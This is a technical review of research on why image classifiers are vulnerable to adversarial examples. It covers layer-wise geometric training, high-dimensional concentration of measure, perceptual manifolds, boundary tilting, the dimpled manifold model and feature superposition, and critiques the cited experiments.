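Adversarial training works on the network's output and leaves the hidden layers to arrange themselves. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, controlled the arrangement directly and used no adversarial examples. They trained one hidden layer at a time, froze it, and moved on to the next. Each layer minimised

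$$\Big|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-\alpha\Big|+\beta J$$

Here $d_F$ is the sum of squared distances between images of different classes, $d_B$ is the same sum within classes, and $J$ is the error of a temporary readout with fixed random weights. The target ratio $\alpha$ sets how strongly a layer should separate the classes relative to their spread.

The layer-wise networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units and were trained on MNIST and on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. Their clean accuracy was similar to that of a network trained end to end. Under both FGSM and random noise, accuracy fell more slowly when the class was read from deeper layers, and the layer-wise networks were more robust than the end-to-end one. In a small test on the digits 0 and 1, the two classes still formed clusters under an FGSM limit of 0.15, although the boundary between them became crowded.

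The depth effect is the opposite of what Su and colleagues found in standard networks, where nearest-mean classifiers worked on attacked images in early layers and failed in late ones. So attacked images don't have to become harder to classify with depth. A layer that compresses the differences within a class can also remove some of the perturbation before the next layer receives it.

Ren and colleagues link the result to how the activations' variance is spread across directions. In the layer-wise networks, the variance fell off faster among the weaker directions, which suggests that small input changes have fewer ways to produce large changes in the activation. However, FGSM takes only one gradient step, and the hidden units use tanh, whose slope is nearly zero for large inputs, so gradient masking could explain part of the result. Gradient masking can't explain the random-noise results,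 but random noise is much easier to resist. A test with PGD or a gradient-free attack would be more convincing.

### A slower shift or a harder target

Cianfarani and colleagues describe their findings as correlations. The partial training experiments give stronger evidence of causation, because changing chosen layers also changed robustness. But adversarial training changes the growth of perturbations, the confidence of outputs, the similarity between layers and possibly the dimension of each class's region, so it is hard to tell which of these delays the shift.

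The delay and the robustness could also be one effect. In the relative-progress model from the discussion of perturbation growth, an example crosses when its progress toward the wrong class reaches 0.5. Suppose progress grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer in a standard network with six hidden layers, and by 1.3 in a robust one. The table shows the crossing layer for two perturbations, one slightly more than twice the size of the other.

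| Progress at the input | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Layer 6 | Never |
| 0.104 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |

Slower growth has made the robust network harder to fool. At the larger perturbation size, the example crosses two layers later in the robust network than in the standard one. But an attack that only just succeeds crosses at layer 6 in both networks. Such an attack takes about the smaller perturbation in the standard network and about the larger one in the robust network.

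The experiments compared networks at the same perturbation limit, which corresponds to reading across the second row. That comparison is unequal. Using the same PGD attack, Bakiskan and colleagues measured a loss of 38.1 in the standard ResNet and 1.6 in the adversarially trained one, so the attack overshot the boundary much farther in the standard network. From the overshoot alone, one would expect an earlier crossing there.

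A fairer comparison would use only images that fool each network and stop every attack when the wrong class leads the correct one by the same amount, after adjusting for the scale of the logits. If the wrong class then overtook the correct one at the same layer in both kinds of network, adversarial training would have increased the perturbation an attack needs without changing how the attack moves through the layers. If this still happened later in robust networks, their layers would be delaying the shift in some other way.

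## Explanations from the number of dimensions

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, but attacks still defeat the most robust networks with changes that people barely notice. So almost any image has another image close to it that the network misclassifies. Several researchers attribute this to the number of values, or dimensions, in an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 and a standard ImageNet image has 150,528, and distances are counterintuitive in spaces with that many dimensions.

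These explanations deal with pixels and final labels. They may explain why a small change is enough to fool a network, but working out the layer at which an example crosses to the wrong class takes further reasoning.

### Most points lie near a boundary

Imagine all possible images with $n$ values between 0 and 1, which together form an $n$-dimensional cube. Divide them into two classes by average brightness, with the boundary at 0.5. For a random image, the sum of the values has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/12}$. The shortest way to the boundary is to shift every value equally, and changing the sum by $s$ in this way takes a perturbation of Euclidean length $s/\sqrt{n}$. The typical distance to the boundary is therefore

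$$\frac{\sqrt{n/12}}{\sqrt{n}}=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}}\approx 0.29$$

The number of dimensions, $n$, cancels out of the distance from an image to the boundary, so that distance stays the same as $n$ grows. The distance between two random images grows as about $\sqrt{n/6}$, which is 23 for CIFAR-10 and 158 for ImageNet.

Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure, and it doesn't depend on the boundary being flat. If a set of any shape fills at least half of the cube, at most $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}$ of the cube lies farther than $\epsilon$ from it. For $\epsilon=1$ this is about 4%, so about 96% or more of all possible images lie within a distance of 1 from the set. A change of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by 4.6 brightness levels out of 255. In an ImageNet image, it shifts each value by less than one level.

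In 2018, Justin Gilmer and co-workers applied high-dimensional geometry to adversarial examples, using artificial data on concentric spheres. Ali Shafahi and co-workers then derived a result for images in the cube. They assumed that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to class $i$. The other classes together then fill more than half, so nearly every point is close to one of them. For a random image of class $i$, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that an adversarial example exists within distance $\epsilon$, is at least

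$$1-U_i\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

Here $U_i$ is the highest density that class $i$ reaches in the cube, on a scale where images spread evenly over the cube have a density of 1. If $U_i$ stays bounded as the number of dimensions grows, the probability approaches 1 for any fixed average change per pixel, so even a perfect classifier would have adversarial examples.

### Real classes are much more compact

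Images spread evenly over the cube look like noise, but photographs of one kind of object fill only a tiny part of it, so their density there can be very high. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested how badly real images violate the assumption.

They drew the smallest box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary, and computed

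$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{n}$$

For photographs of vegetable seeds, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80 at 32×32 pixels and 2.91 at 96×96. Even at 0.80, a class fits into about $10^{-1067}$ of the cube. With a density that high, the lower bound is negative for perturbations of realistic size, so it guarantees nothing. The bound becomes informative at $\lambda=0.80$ only when the attack changes a typical value by about half of the full brightness range, which would ruin the picture.

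The exact values of $\lambda$ are uncertain because the seed dataset has only 300 photographs per class, far fewer than the thousands of dimensions. The researchers added about 100 flipped, rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies of each photograph, but new photographs of the same seeds might well fall outside the box. Still, the boxes are so small that even a large error in $\lambda$ would leave the bound useless.

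In earlier theoretical work, Pal and co-workers showed that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is compact, while a guarantee that one exists also requires the classes to be well separated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues think this separation generally can't be checked for real images. So concentration of measure makes adversarial examples unavoidable for data that resemble noise, but whether it does so for photographs remains open.

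### Higher resolution and smaller changes

The same team then measured the effect of increasing the number of dimensions. They shrank high-resolution images to four sizes, from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels, so that the content stayed the same across sizes. Their three datasets contained vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators, which the networks had to tell apart. For each dataset and size, they trained four kinds of network, once without a defence and once with each of three defences, making 192 trained networks in all. They attacked these networks with a version of PGD tuned to find the smallest successful change.

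The table shows the change that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The study reports the mean squared change. I converted this to its square root and the corresponding Euclidean length, and changed nothing else.

| Dataset | Change per value (levels of 255), 64×64 | Change per value, 400×400 | Total length, 64×64 | Total length, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
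| Seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI generators | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Attacks needed a smaller change per value at the higher resolution on all three datasets. The food images give the cleanest comparison, because the same network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was the most robust at every size. On the seeds, a different network was the most robust at 64×64, which may have enlarged the drop in the change needed.

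However, the total length of the change rose. The larger images have 39 times as many values, so the change per value would have fallen by a factor of 6.25 if the required length had stayed constant, as in the brightness example. It would not have fallen at all if attackers could do no better than enlarge the low-resolution pattern along with the picture. The measured factors, between 2.4 and 4.8, lie between these two cases.

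The results for one of the four designs are harder to explain by geometry alone. This design uses CLIP's image encoder, which receives every image at 224×224 pixels, so the number of values entering the encoder never changed. On the food images, fooling the undefended version still required a mean squared change 6.5 times smaller at 400×400 than at 64×64. The attacker may have gained from controlling more pixels before the resizing, or the classifier may have relied on fine details that exist only in sharper images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the overall trend.

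### The cost of choosing the wrong class

The region outside the original class usually fills more than half of the cube, but the region of a single target class may be much smaller. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theory to targeted attacks. If the target region fills a share $V$ of the cube, the attacker needs at most an extra distance of about

$$\epsilon_0=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V)}{\pi}}$$

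This is 0.86 for one of ten equally large classes, 1.48 for one of a thousand, and only 8.6 for a class that fills $10^{-100}$ of the cube. The extra distance doesn't grow with the number of pixels, so its contribution to the average change per pixel shrinks toward zero as images get larger. The proof relies on the same density assumption as before, so it doesn't cover real photographs either.

In the experiments, a targeted attack needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one, averaged over all targets, or 1.5 to 2 times the Euclidean length. The hardest target needed up to 6.5 times the mean squared change, or about 2.5 times the length.

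The difference in mean squared change shrank as resolution increased on all three datasets, as the theory predicts. Much of that decrease comes from dividing by more pixels. On the food images, the extra length rose from 1.7 to 3.2. The ratio between targeted and untargeted attacks fell on the seed and food images, but on the AI-generated images it was higher at 400×400 than at 64×64. The researchers suspect that numerical fluctuations caused the higher ratio, because the perturbations were extremely small.

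Some target classes were clearly harder to reach than others. The team computed how hard it was to reach each target class from each original class, but published only the conclusion that every target could be reached from every original class. The unpublished figures would help to explain the differences between class pairs, especially if someone added the layers at which the examples cross into the target class.

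Minimal targeted attacks could also show whether speed depends on the length of the perturbation or on the distance past the boundary. They push an image farther than untargeted attacks but stop as soon as they reach the target. Targeted examples should therefore cross earlier if length sets the speed, but the extra length should make little difference if distance past the boundary sets it. The study did not test this.

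### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, shift attention from the number of pixels to the set of images that a network accepts as a given class. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in an image and $p(c\mid x)$ is the network's confidence in class $c$. For "cat", the set contains photographs of cats but also any noise image that the network classifies as a cat with more than 90% confidence.

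They sampled the set much as Pócoš and colleagues made their rubbish-class images, starting from random noise and stopping when the network's confidence passed 90%. They repeated this up to a million times per class and measured how many directions the resulting images spread over. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, the participation ratio is

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

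With equal variance in three directions and none elsewhere, the ratio is 3. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is $36/18=2$, because one direction has most of the variance.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a wide residual network with 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and no robustness, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second method, which uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 reached more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP gave similarly high values, even for a prompt of random letters.

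Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks accept exponentially more images as cats than people do. In their view, adversarial examples exist because the network's "cat" set fills so much of the space that every image of a dog or airplane is close to it.

The figure of 3,060 is a participation ratio, which measures how evenly the sampled images spread out. Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, because a network's confidence changes continuously and an image at 95% can move slightly in any direction and stay above 90%. The samples began as noise, and a million images of pure noise would score about 3,063. Tiny changes to noise are enough for a standard network to classify it as a cat, so the samples keep nearly all of the noise's spread. This shows that images confidently classified as cats lie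 near almost every random image, but it is weak evidence about the overall shape of the set.

### The test across 18 networks

If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and those manifolds should be farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, and both held. The most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250. The squared distance from a noise image to the sampled point was close to zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Distances from photographs followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter.

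In the most robust networks, some samples looked like the right animal. One network that classified 71% of images correctly under attack had ratios of 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and its samples from these classes were recognisable. A network with 43% accuracy under attack had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and its samples looked like noise.

The two correlations may not be independent. A robust network responds weakly to small changes, so the search has to move farther from the starting noise. The farther it moves, the less of the noise's even spread remains, which lowers the participation ratio. Low dimension could therefore result from robustness, and the comparison can't show which causes which. Measuring the participation ratio again with every search started from photographs would help test this explanation.

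The 90% threshold also favours the expected result. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident even on photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks often exceed 95%. The same threshold is therefore much stricter for a robust network, and could push its perceptual manifold farther away.

### How distance depends on dimension

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues model a perceptual manifold as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. They estimate the average squared distance from a random image as

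$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\;\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R_{\mathrm{eff}}\Big\}^2$$

The image and the centre differ by a random amount in each coordinate, and the square of that difference averages $1/6$. The ellipsoid has no extent in $D-d$ directions, so the image has to move the whole difference in those directions, which gives the first term. In the other $d$ directions, the image is about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid extends part of the way to the image. $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

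The researchers drew the radii evenly between 6 and 30, so $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is about 19.3. For $D=3072$, the formula gives these values:

| Dimensions of the ellipsoid | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 509 | 22.6 |
| 250 | 470 | 21.7 |
| 3,060 | 13 | 3.6 |
| 3,072 | 11 | 3.3 |

The paper gives about 50 for the full-dimensional case, while the formula gives 11. The formula is probably too low because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. The ellipsoid is narrow in some directions, and a random image extends beyond it in those directions. Solving for the nearest point on the actual ellipsoid gives about 52.

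With either value, the model supports the claim that distance falls sharply as dimension rises, but it doesn't explain why adversarial perturbations are as small as they are. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the Carlini and Wagner perturbations on the CIFAR-10 network of Pócoš and colleagues had an average length of 0.21.

The model also gives little reason to think that networks must reach the dimension of natural images to become robust. Reducing the dimension from 3,060 to 250 achieves more than 90% of the possible increase in squared distance from a random point. The most robust networks, at about 250, still misclassify more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack, so something other than this distance must account for much of their remaining vulnerability.

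In the network with 43% accuracy under attack, frogs had the highest participation ratio and dogs the lowest. If a more spread-out class is easier to reach, as this account suggests, targeted attacks should need smaller changes to get an image classified as a frog than as a dog. Pócoš and colleagues found that noise images mostly ended up as frogs, which fits this idea. But photographs tend to end up in classes similar to their own, such as cats in dogs, so the size of the target region can't be the only factor. Salvatore and colleagues did not compare how large a change attacks needed for different pairs of classes.

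### Directions the training data never use

If real images occupy only 10 to 40 dimensions, the training data barely vary in thousands of other directions. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that these unused directions are the main source of adversarial examples. They use "ambient dimension" for the number of pixel values and "intrinsic dimension" for the number of directions in which the data vary locally. An off-manifold attack moves an image outside the directions in which the data vary, while an on-manifold attack stays within them and tends to change what a person would see as well.

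A grey border around a digit shows how an unused direction can become a weakness. Suppose the border adds 372 pixels, all with a value of 0.5 in every image, and training gives each a weight of 0.01. Together they add $372\times0.5\times0.01=1.86$ to a unit's input. During training, this works like a constant term and does no harm. An attacker who brightens every border pixel by 0.1 adds another 0.37 without changing the digit.

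Haldar and colleagues proved a version of this for ReLU networks with two layers of weights, trained on clustered data with two possible labels until their weights settle into a stable direction. As the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension grows, the L-infinity size that is enough for an off-manifold attack shrinks toward zero, while the L2 size levels off. For on-manifold attacks, neither size shrinks to zero. These sizes are upper limits on the perturbation needed, so smaller attacks may exist.

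One test of the idea added grey borders to MNIST images, which increased the number of pixels without adding information. Networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to fool. In a second test, ResNet-18 networks had to distinguish dogs from churches at 64×64, 128×128 and 320×320 pixels. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed, rising from 20.9 to 22.8 by one method, but accuracy under attack fell as the resolution rose.

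The dog and church result has another possible explanation. The attack had a fixed L-infinity limit, so the perturbation's L2 size could grow with the number of pixels. As in the argument for FGSM, many small changes can add up to a large one even if none of them leaves the data manifold. The border experiment is more convincing because the researchers also limited the L2 size, and because the added pixels contained nothing to learn.

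Haldar and colleagues also argue that adversarial training closes the gap because perturbing the training images in every direction leaves no direction unused. They do not test this explanation. It is compatible with the link Salvatore and colleagues draw between robustness and fewer dimensions, because the two claims concern different sets of images. Adversarial training spreads the training images into more directions, and as a result the network accepts a narrower range of images as each class.

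### How many directions an attack needs

An attacker who can change only some pixels has fewer directions available. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) limited PGD to a random subset of pixel values and measured how often it succeeded. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the success rate dropped markedly only when the subset contained less than about 10% of the values.

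For a perturbation limit $\epsilon$ in the Lp norm, the success rate depended almost entirely on one number:

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

Here $d$ is the number of values the attacker can change, $n$ is the total number of values, and $q$ is 1 for L-infinity and 2 for L2. The table shows how much larger the limit must be to keep the same success rate.

| Share of values the attacker can change | L-infinity | L2 |
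|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 |

The formula follows from a single weighted sum $w\cdot x+b$. An attacker limited to a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ in the Lp norm can change the sum by at most $\epsilon\,\|w\|_q$, where the norm includes only the weights of the available pixels. The weights of a random tenth of the pixels account for about a tenth of the total $\sum_i|w_i|^q$. Taking the $q$-th root gives the factor in the formula.

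Under an L1 limit, the best attack on a weighted sum puts the whole change on the pixel with the largest weight. A random tenth of the pixels probably contains a weight almost as large as the maximum, so restricting the attack to those pixels weakens it only slightly. The formula holds only partly in this case, and the L1 attack may also have worked poorly at large limits.

Godfrey and colleagues take the good fit for L2 and L-infinity as support for the view that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly near each image. The bound from Shafahi and colleagues would suggest that an attack's success depends only on $\epsilon$ for both norms, which doesn't obviously match the measurements. But that bound comes from a chain of inequalities and wasn't meant to predict success rates.

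### Why random noise usually fails

If a wrong class is so close, random noise might reach it by chance. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, using networks that each distinguish two classes. They found the smallest successful attack on each image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that length. The table shows the percentage of vulnerable test images for which at least one of the 2,000 caused an error. Each figure is a median over several pairs of classes.

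| Maximum noise length | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the attack | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 5 times the attack | 2.57 | 13.35 | 5.1 |
| 10 times the attack | 40.57 | 57.43 | 36.07 |

ImageNet images have about 50 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, noise of up to 10 times the length succeeded for only 2.5% of images with a ResNet-50 and 1.4% with a VGG19.

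Sutton and colleagues explain this by considering an image near a flat boundary. In $n$ dimensions, noise typically has only $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length in the direction of the boundary, and they prove that the chance of noise pushing the image across becomes exponentially small as $n$ grows.

Assuming that the boundary is flat underestimates how often random noise crosses it. Under this assumption, CIFAR-10 noise 10 times as long as the attack would have to point toward the boundary by about 5.5 standard deviations more than average. With 2,000 attempts per image, that would happen for about 3 images in 100,000, but the measured share was 41%. The boundary may curve around the image, or the search may have missed smaller attacks.

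Random noise can stay harmless only if typical images are some distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also constructed a case in which that distance shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, and random noise keeps causing errors. Even when the distance is large enough to protect against noise, the network can still be vulnerable to attacks. On CIFAR-10, adding even large noise during training hardly reduced this vulnerability and lowered accuracy considerably.

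### From distance in pixels to depth

The distance to a wrong class in pixel space doesn't determine the crossing layer. For example, two networks with four hidden layers could need the same smallest change to misclassify an image. In the first, the activation might have covered 30%, 55%, 60% and 65% of the way to the wrong class after each successive layer, so the example crosses at layer 2. In the second, it might have covered 2%, 5%, 15% and 65%, so the example crosses at layer 4.

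With added assumptions about the layers, these accounts lead to some predictions about depth. An off-manifold push hardly changes which real images are nearest. If the early layers preserve this, the example's nearest neighbours in those layers should still come from its original class, however close it is to being misclassified. This fits the L1 and L2 examples that Pócoš and colleagues found near the correct class, but not their PGD examples, which must also have moved along directions that distinguish real classes.

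The subspace formula allows a more precise test. According to Godfrey and colleagues, PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.01 on all pixels should succeed about as often as PGD with a limit of 0.1 on a random tenth of them. In a linear model, both attacks also go equally far past the boundary. If that distance sets the convergence speed, their examples should cross at the same layer. If the number of changed pixels also has an effect, the crossing layers should differ. Godfrey and colleagues measured only success rates, so their paper does not test this prediction.

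## Explanations from the shape of boundaries and the overlap of features

Two networks can classify the same photographs equally well and still differ greatly in how easily an attack fools them. The number of input dimensions can't explain this difference, because both networks receive the same images. Several researchers have instead studied where training places the boundaries between classes and how a network stores the features it uses to tell classes apart.

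### Many small changes to one sum

The argument behind FGSM comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. For a unit with weights $w$, the largest shift that changes of $\epsilon$ per input can produce is

$$w\cdot\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\epsilon\|w\|_1$$

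Suppose a unit takes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image as input and each weight has a magnitude of 0.05. The L1 norm of its weights is then 39.2, so changing each pixel by 0.1 can shift the weighted sum by 3.9. If the signs of these changes were random, the sum would typically shift by only 0.14.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, which is a single weighted sum followed by a fixed curve. Their model's error rate in distinguishing 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% under FGSM with $\epsilon=0.25$. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of MNIST digits at the same setting. They take the success of such a crude attack as evidence that deep networks are nearly linear too, which they attribute partly to designers choosing units like ReLU that make training easier.

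The overshoot explanation for PGD's early crossing relies on the same near-linearity. But the linear argument applies equally to a unit in the first layer and to the whole network treated as one sum, so it doesn't predict at which layer the crossing happens.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the weighted sum of the image's own pixels also grows with the number of pixels, so the perturbation's effect relative to that sum may not grow. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels by interpolation and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

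This objection depends on what the extra pixels contain. Interpolated pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, so the image's sum grows as fast as the attacker's shift. If the terms of the sum were independent and as often negative as positive, the image's sum would grow only with the square root of the number of pixels, and the shift would eventually exceed it.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed two classes for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. An attack has to turn the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which changes the true class. So linearity and many dimensions aren't enough to cause adversarial examples, because the boundary must also lie close to the data.

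A boundary can come close to the data by tilting. Take the line that joins the average images of two classes, a distance $D$ apart. The nearest-mean classifier has its boundary halfway along this line and perpendicular to it. If the boundary still passes through the midpoint but its perpendicular makes an angle $\theta$ with the line, the distance from either average to the boundary is

$$\frac{D}{2}\cos\theta$$

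A boundary tilted by 80 degrees is 17% as far away as an untilted one. Tanay and Griffin call the tilt angle $\theta$ the deviation angle and use it to measure how strong a classifier's adversarial examples are.

Tilting the boundary along a direction in which images barely vary hardly affects accuracy. In one example, the variance along that direction is a millionth of the variance along the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of normally distributed points, but brings the boundary about six times closer to the class averages.

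The theory covers linear classifiers, and experiments with them showed that weak regularisation (a small penalty on large weights) lets the boundary tilt to fit the training data, while very strong regularisation pushes it toward the nearest-mean boundary. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks with the conjecture that adversarial training removes tilt along low-variance directions. If so, the shortest attack would have to follow directions in which real images vary, so it would change something a person can see.

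### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how a boundary could come close to nearly all images at once. If real images lay on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, the boundary would first move quickly toward the sheet until the two nearly coincided, a phase of training they call clinging. In a slower dimpling phase, the boundary would develop shallow bulges so that it passed just below the images of one class and just above those of the other.

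The dimples can stay shallow because the network's output changes steeply across the sheet. An attacker can change the output by moving an image slightly off the sheet, which is a much shorter move than going along it to a real image of the other class. In this model, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper.

Small networks trained on two- and three-dimensional data showed both phases directly. In a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues found that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated.

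They also compared attacks on and off the manifold. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, using 16 dimensions for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. An L2 version of PGD moved either along this manifold or perpendicular to it, and stopped at the first misclassification. *The dimpled Manifold Model*, another copy of the paper, gives the average perturbation lengths below. The last column is $\sqrt{n/k}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $k$ is the dimension of the manifold.

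| Dataset | Unrestricted attack | Off-manifold | On-manifold | On-manifold relative to unrestricted | $\sqrt{n/k}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

On-manifold attacks needed much longer perturbations than off-manifold ones. Their changes made visual sense on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while off-manifold changes looked like noise. To turn an airplane into a bird, for example, the on-manifold attack recoloured the plane and reshaped its wings.

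However, an attack restricted to $k$ of $n$ dimensions needs a longer perturbation even if those dimensions have nothing to do with real images. For a linear function and randomly chosen directions, the perturbation must be about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as long, and the subspace formula of Godfrey and colleagues gives the same factor for L2. The measured factor is moderately above this value on CIFAR-10, slightly below it on ImageNet and only about half of it on MNIST. Shamir and colleagues' own comparison with random vectors gave a similar result. Adversarial perturbations were about as perpendicular to the manifold as random vectors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but less perpendicular than random vectors on MNIST.

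Most adversarial perturbations may therefore leave the manifold simply because nearly all directions do. In the dimpled model, the network is especially sensitive off the manifold, but the result doesn't require this.

The autoencoders are also imprecise. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while the unrestricted attacks moved images by 1.01 at most. The autoencoders' estimates of the manifold's local directions could still be roughly correct, but they aren't precise enough to show whether such a small change moves an image off the manifold.

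### Useful features that the network learns slowly

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that dimension reduction doesn't make networks robust in practice. It should if the main problem were unused directions in the data, since it removes them. This is a problem for both the dimpled manifold model and an earlier explanation by some of the same researchers, that vulnerability comes from the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension.

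Their new explanation treats directions of high variance as on-manifold and directions of low variance as off-manifold, whether or not they help with classification. In their example, a classifier must tell birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot but overlaps between the groups, since some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Having a beak contributes little variance but separates the groups perfectly, so an ideal classifier would rely heavily on it.

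Gradient descent learns low-variance features slowly. The step size has to be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, which is the high-variance one, and such steps make little progress along the flatter direction. Haldar and colleagues prove for logistic regression and a two-layer linear network that the number of steps needed in the low-variance direction grows with

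$$\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{on}}}{\sigma_{\text{off}}}\right)^2$$

where the two $\sigma$ are the standard deviations along the two kinds of direction. If the on-manifold one is ten times larger, the low-variance weights may need on the order of a hundred times as many steps.

A classifier can label every example correctly before these weights have finished growing. Suppose birds have wing scores $x$ from −1 to 9 and a beak score $y$ of 1, while insects have wing scores from −9 to 1 and a beak score of −1. The rule $x+1.1y>0$ classifies every bird and insect correctly, but the bird with the lowest wing score is only 0.07 from the boundary. With the rule $y>0$, it would be 1 from the boundary.

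This account is nearly the reverse of boundary tilting. In Tanay and Griffin's account, the classifier puts too much weight on an unhelpful low-variance direction, while here it puts too little weight on a helpful one. Both faults could occur in the same network.

To test the idea, Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on ordinary images for far longer than usual. On MNIST, using an optimiser that adapts its steps to the curvature of the loss, accuracy under PGD attacks with a limit of 0.3 rose to about 80%. On CIFAR-10, after 4,000 epochs with a standard optimiser, accuracy at a limit of 8/255 reached about 60%, compared with the 47% they cite for adversarial training. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, did not improve in this way.

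These results are surprisingly good and need to be confirmed with other attacks. Long training can make a network so confident that its loss is almost zero, which gives PGD little gradient to follow. A gradient-free attack, or one that uses the logits directly, would show whether the boundaries had moved away from the images.

### Features that share dimensions

A feature here is a property that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space. A layer with $d$ units has at most $d$ perpendicular directions. In *superposition*, the layer represents more than $d$ features, so some of their directions overlap. This works fairly well on ordinary images because each image activates only a few features.

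Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in 2025, argue that attacks exploit the overlap. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ of length 1, reading feature $j$ from the activation $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$ gives

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right is the interference. If 40 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, an attacker who strengthens each of them by 0.1 raises the "dog" reading by 0.4 without changing the dog feature itself. This is the linear argument with overlaps in place of weights.

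To test it, they designed a task in which one can compute the true class after any change to the input. Each input contains a group of numbers for every class, and the class with the largest total is correct. A linear network compresses this input into fewer hidden values than there are classes. In such a network, the L2 perturbation that most raises class $t$ over class $s$ is proportional to

$$W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$$

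where $W_e$ contains the weights into the hidden layer and $w_t$ and $w_s$ are readout weights. PGD's perturbations had an average cosine similarity to this prediction of 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. Random directions had a similarity of 0.00.

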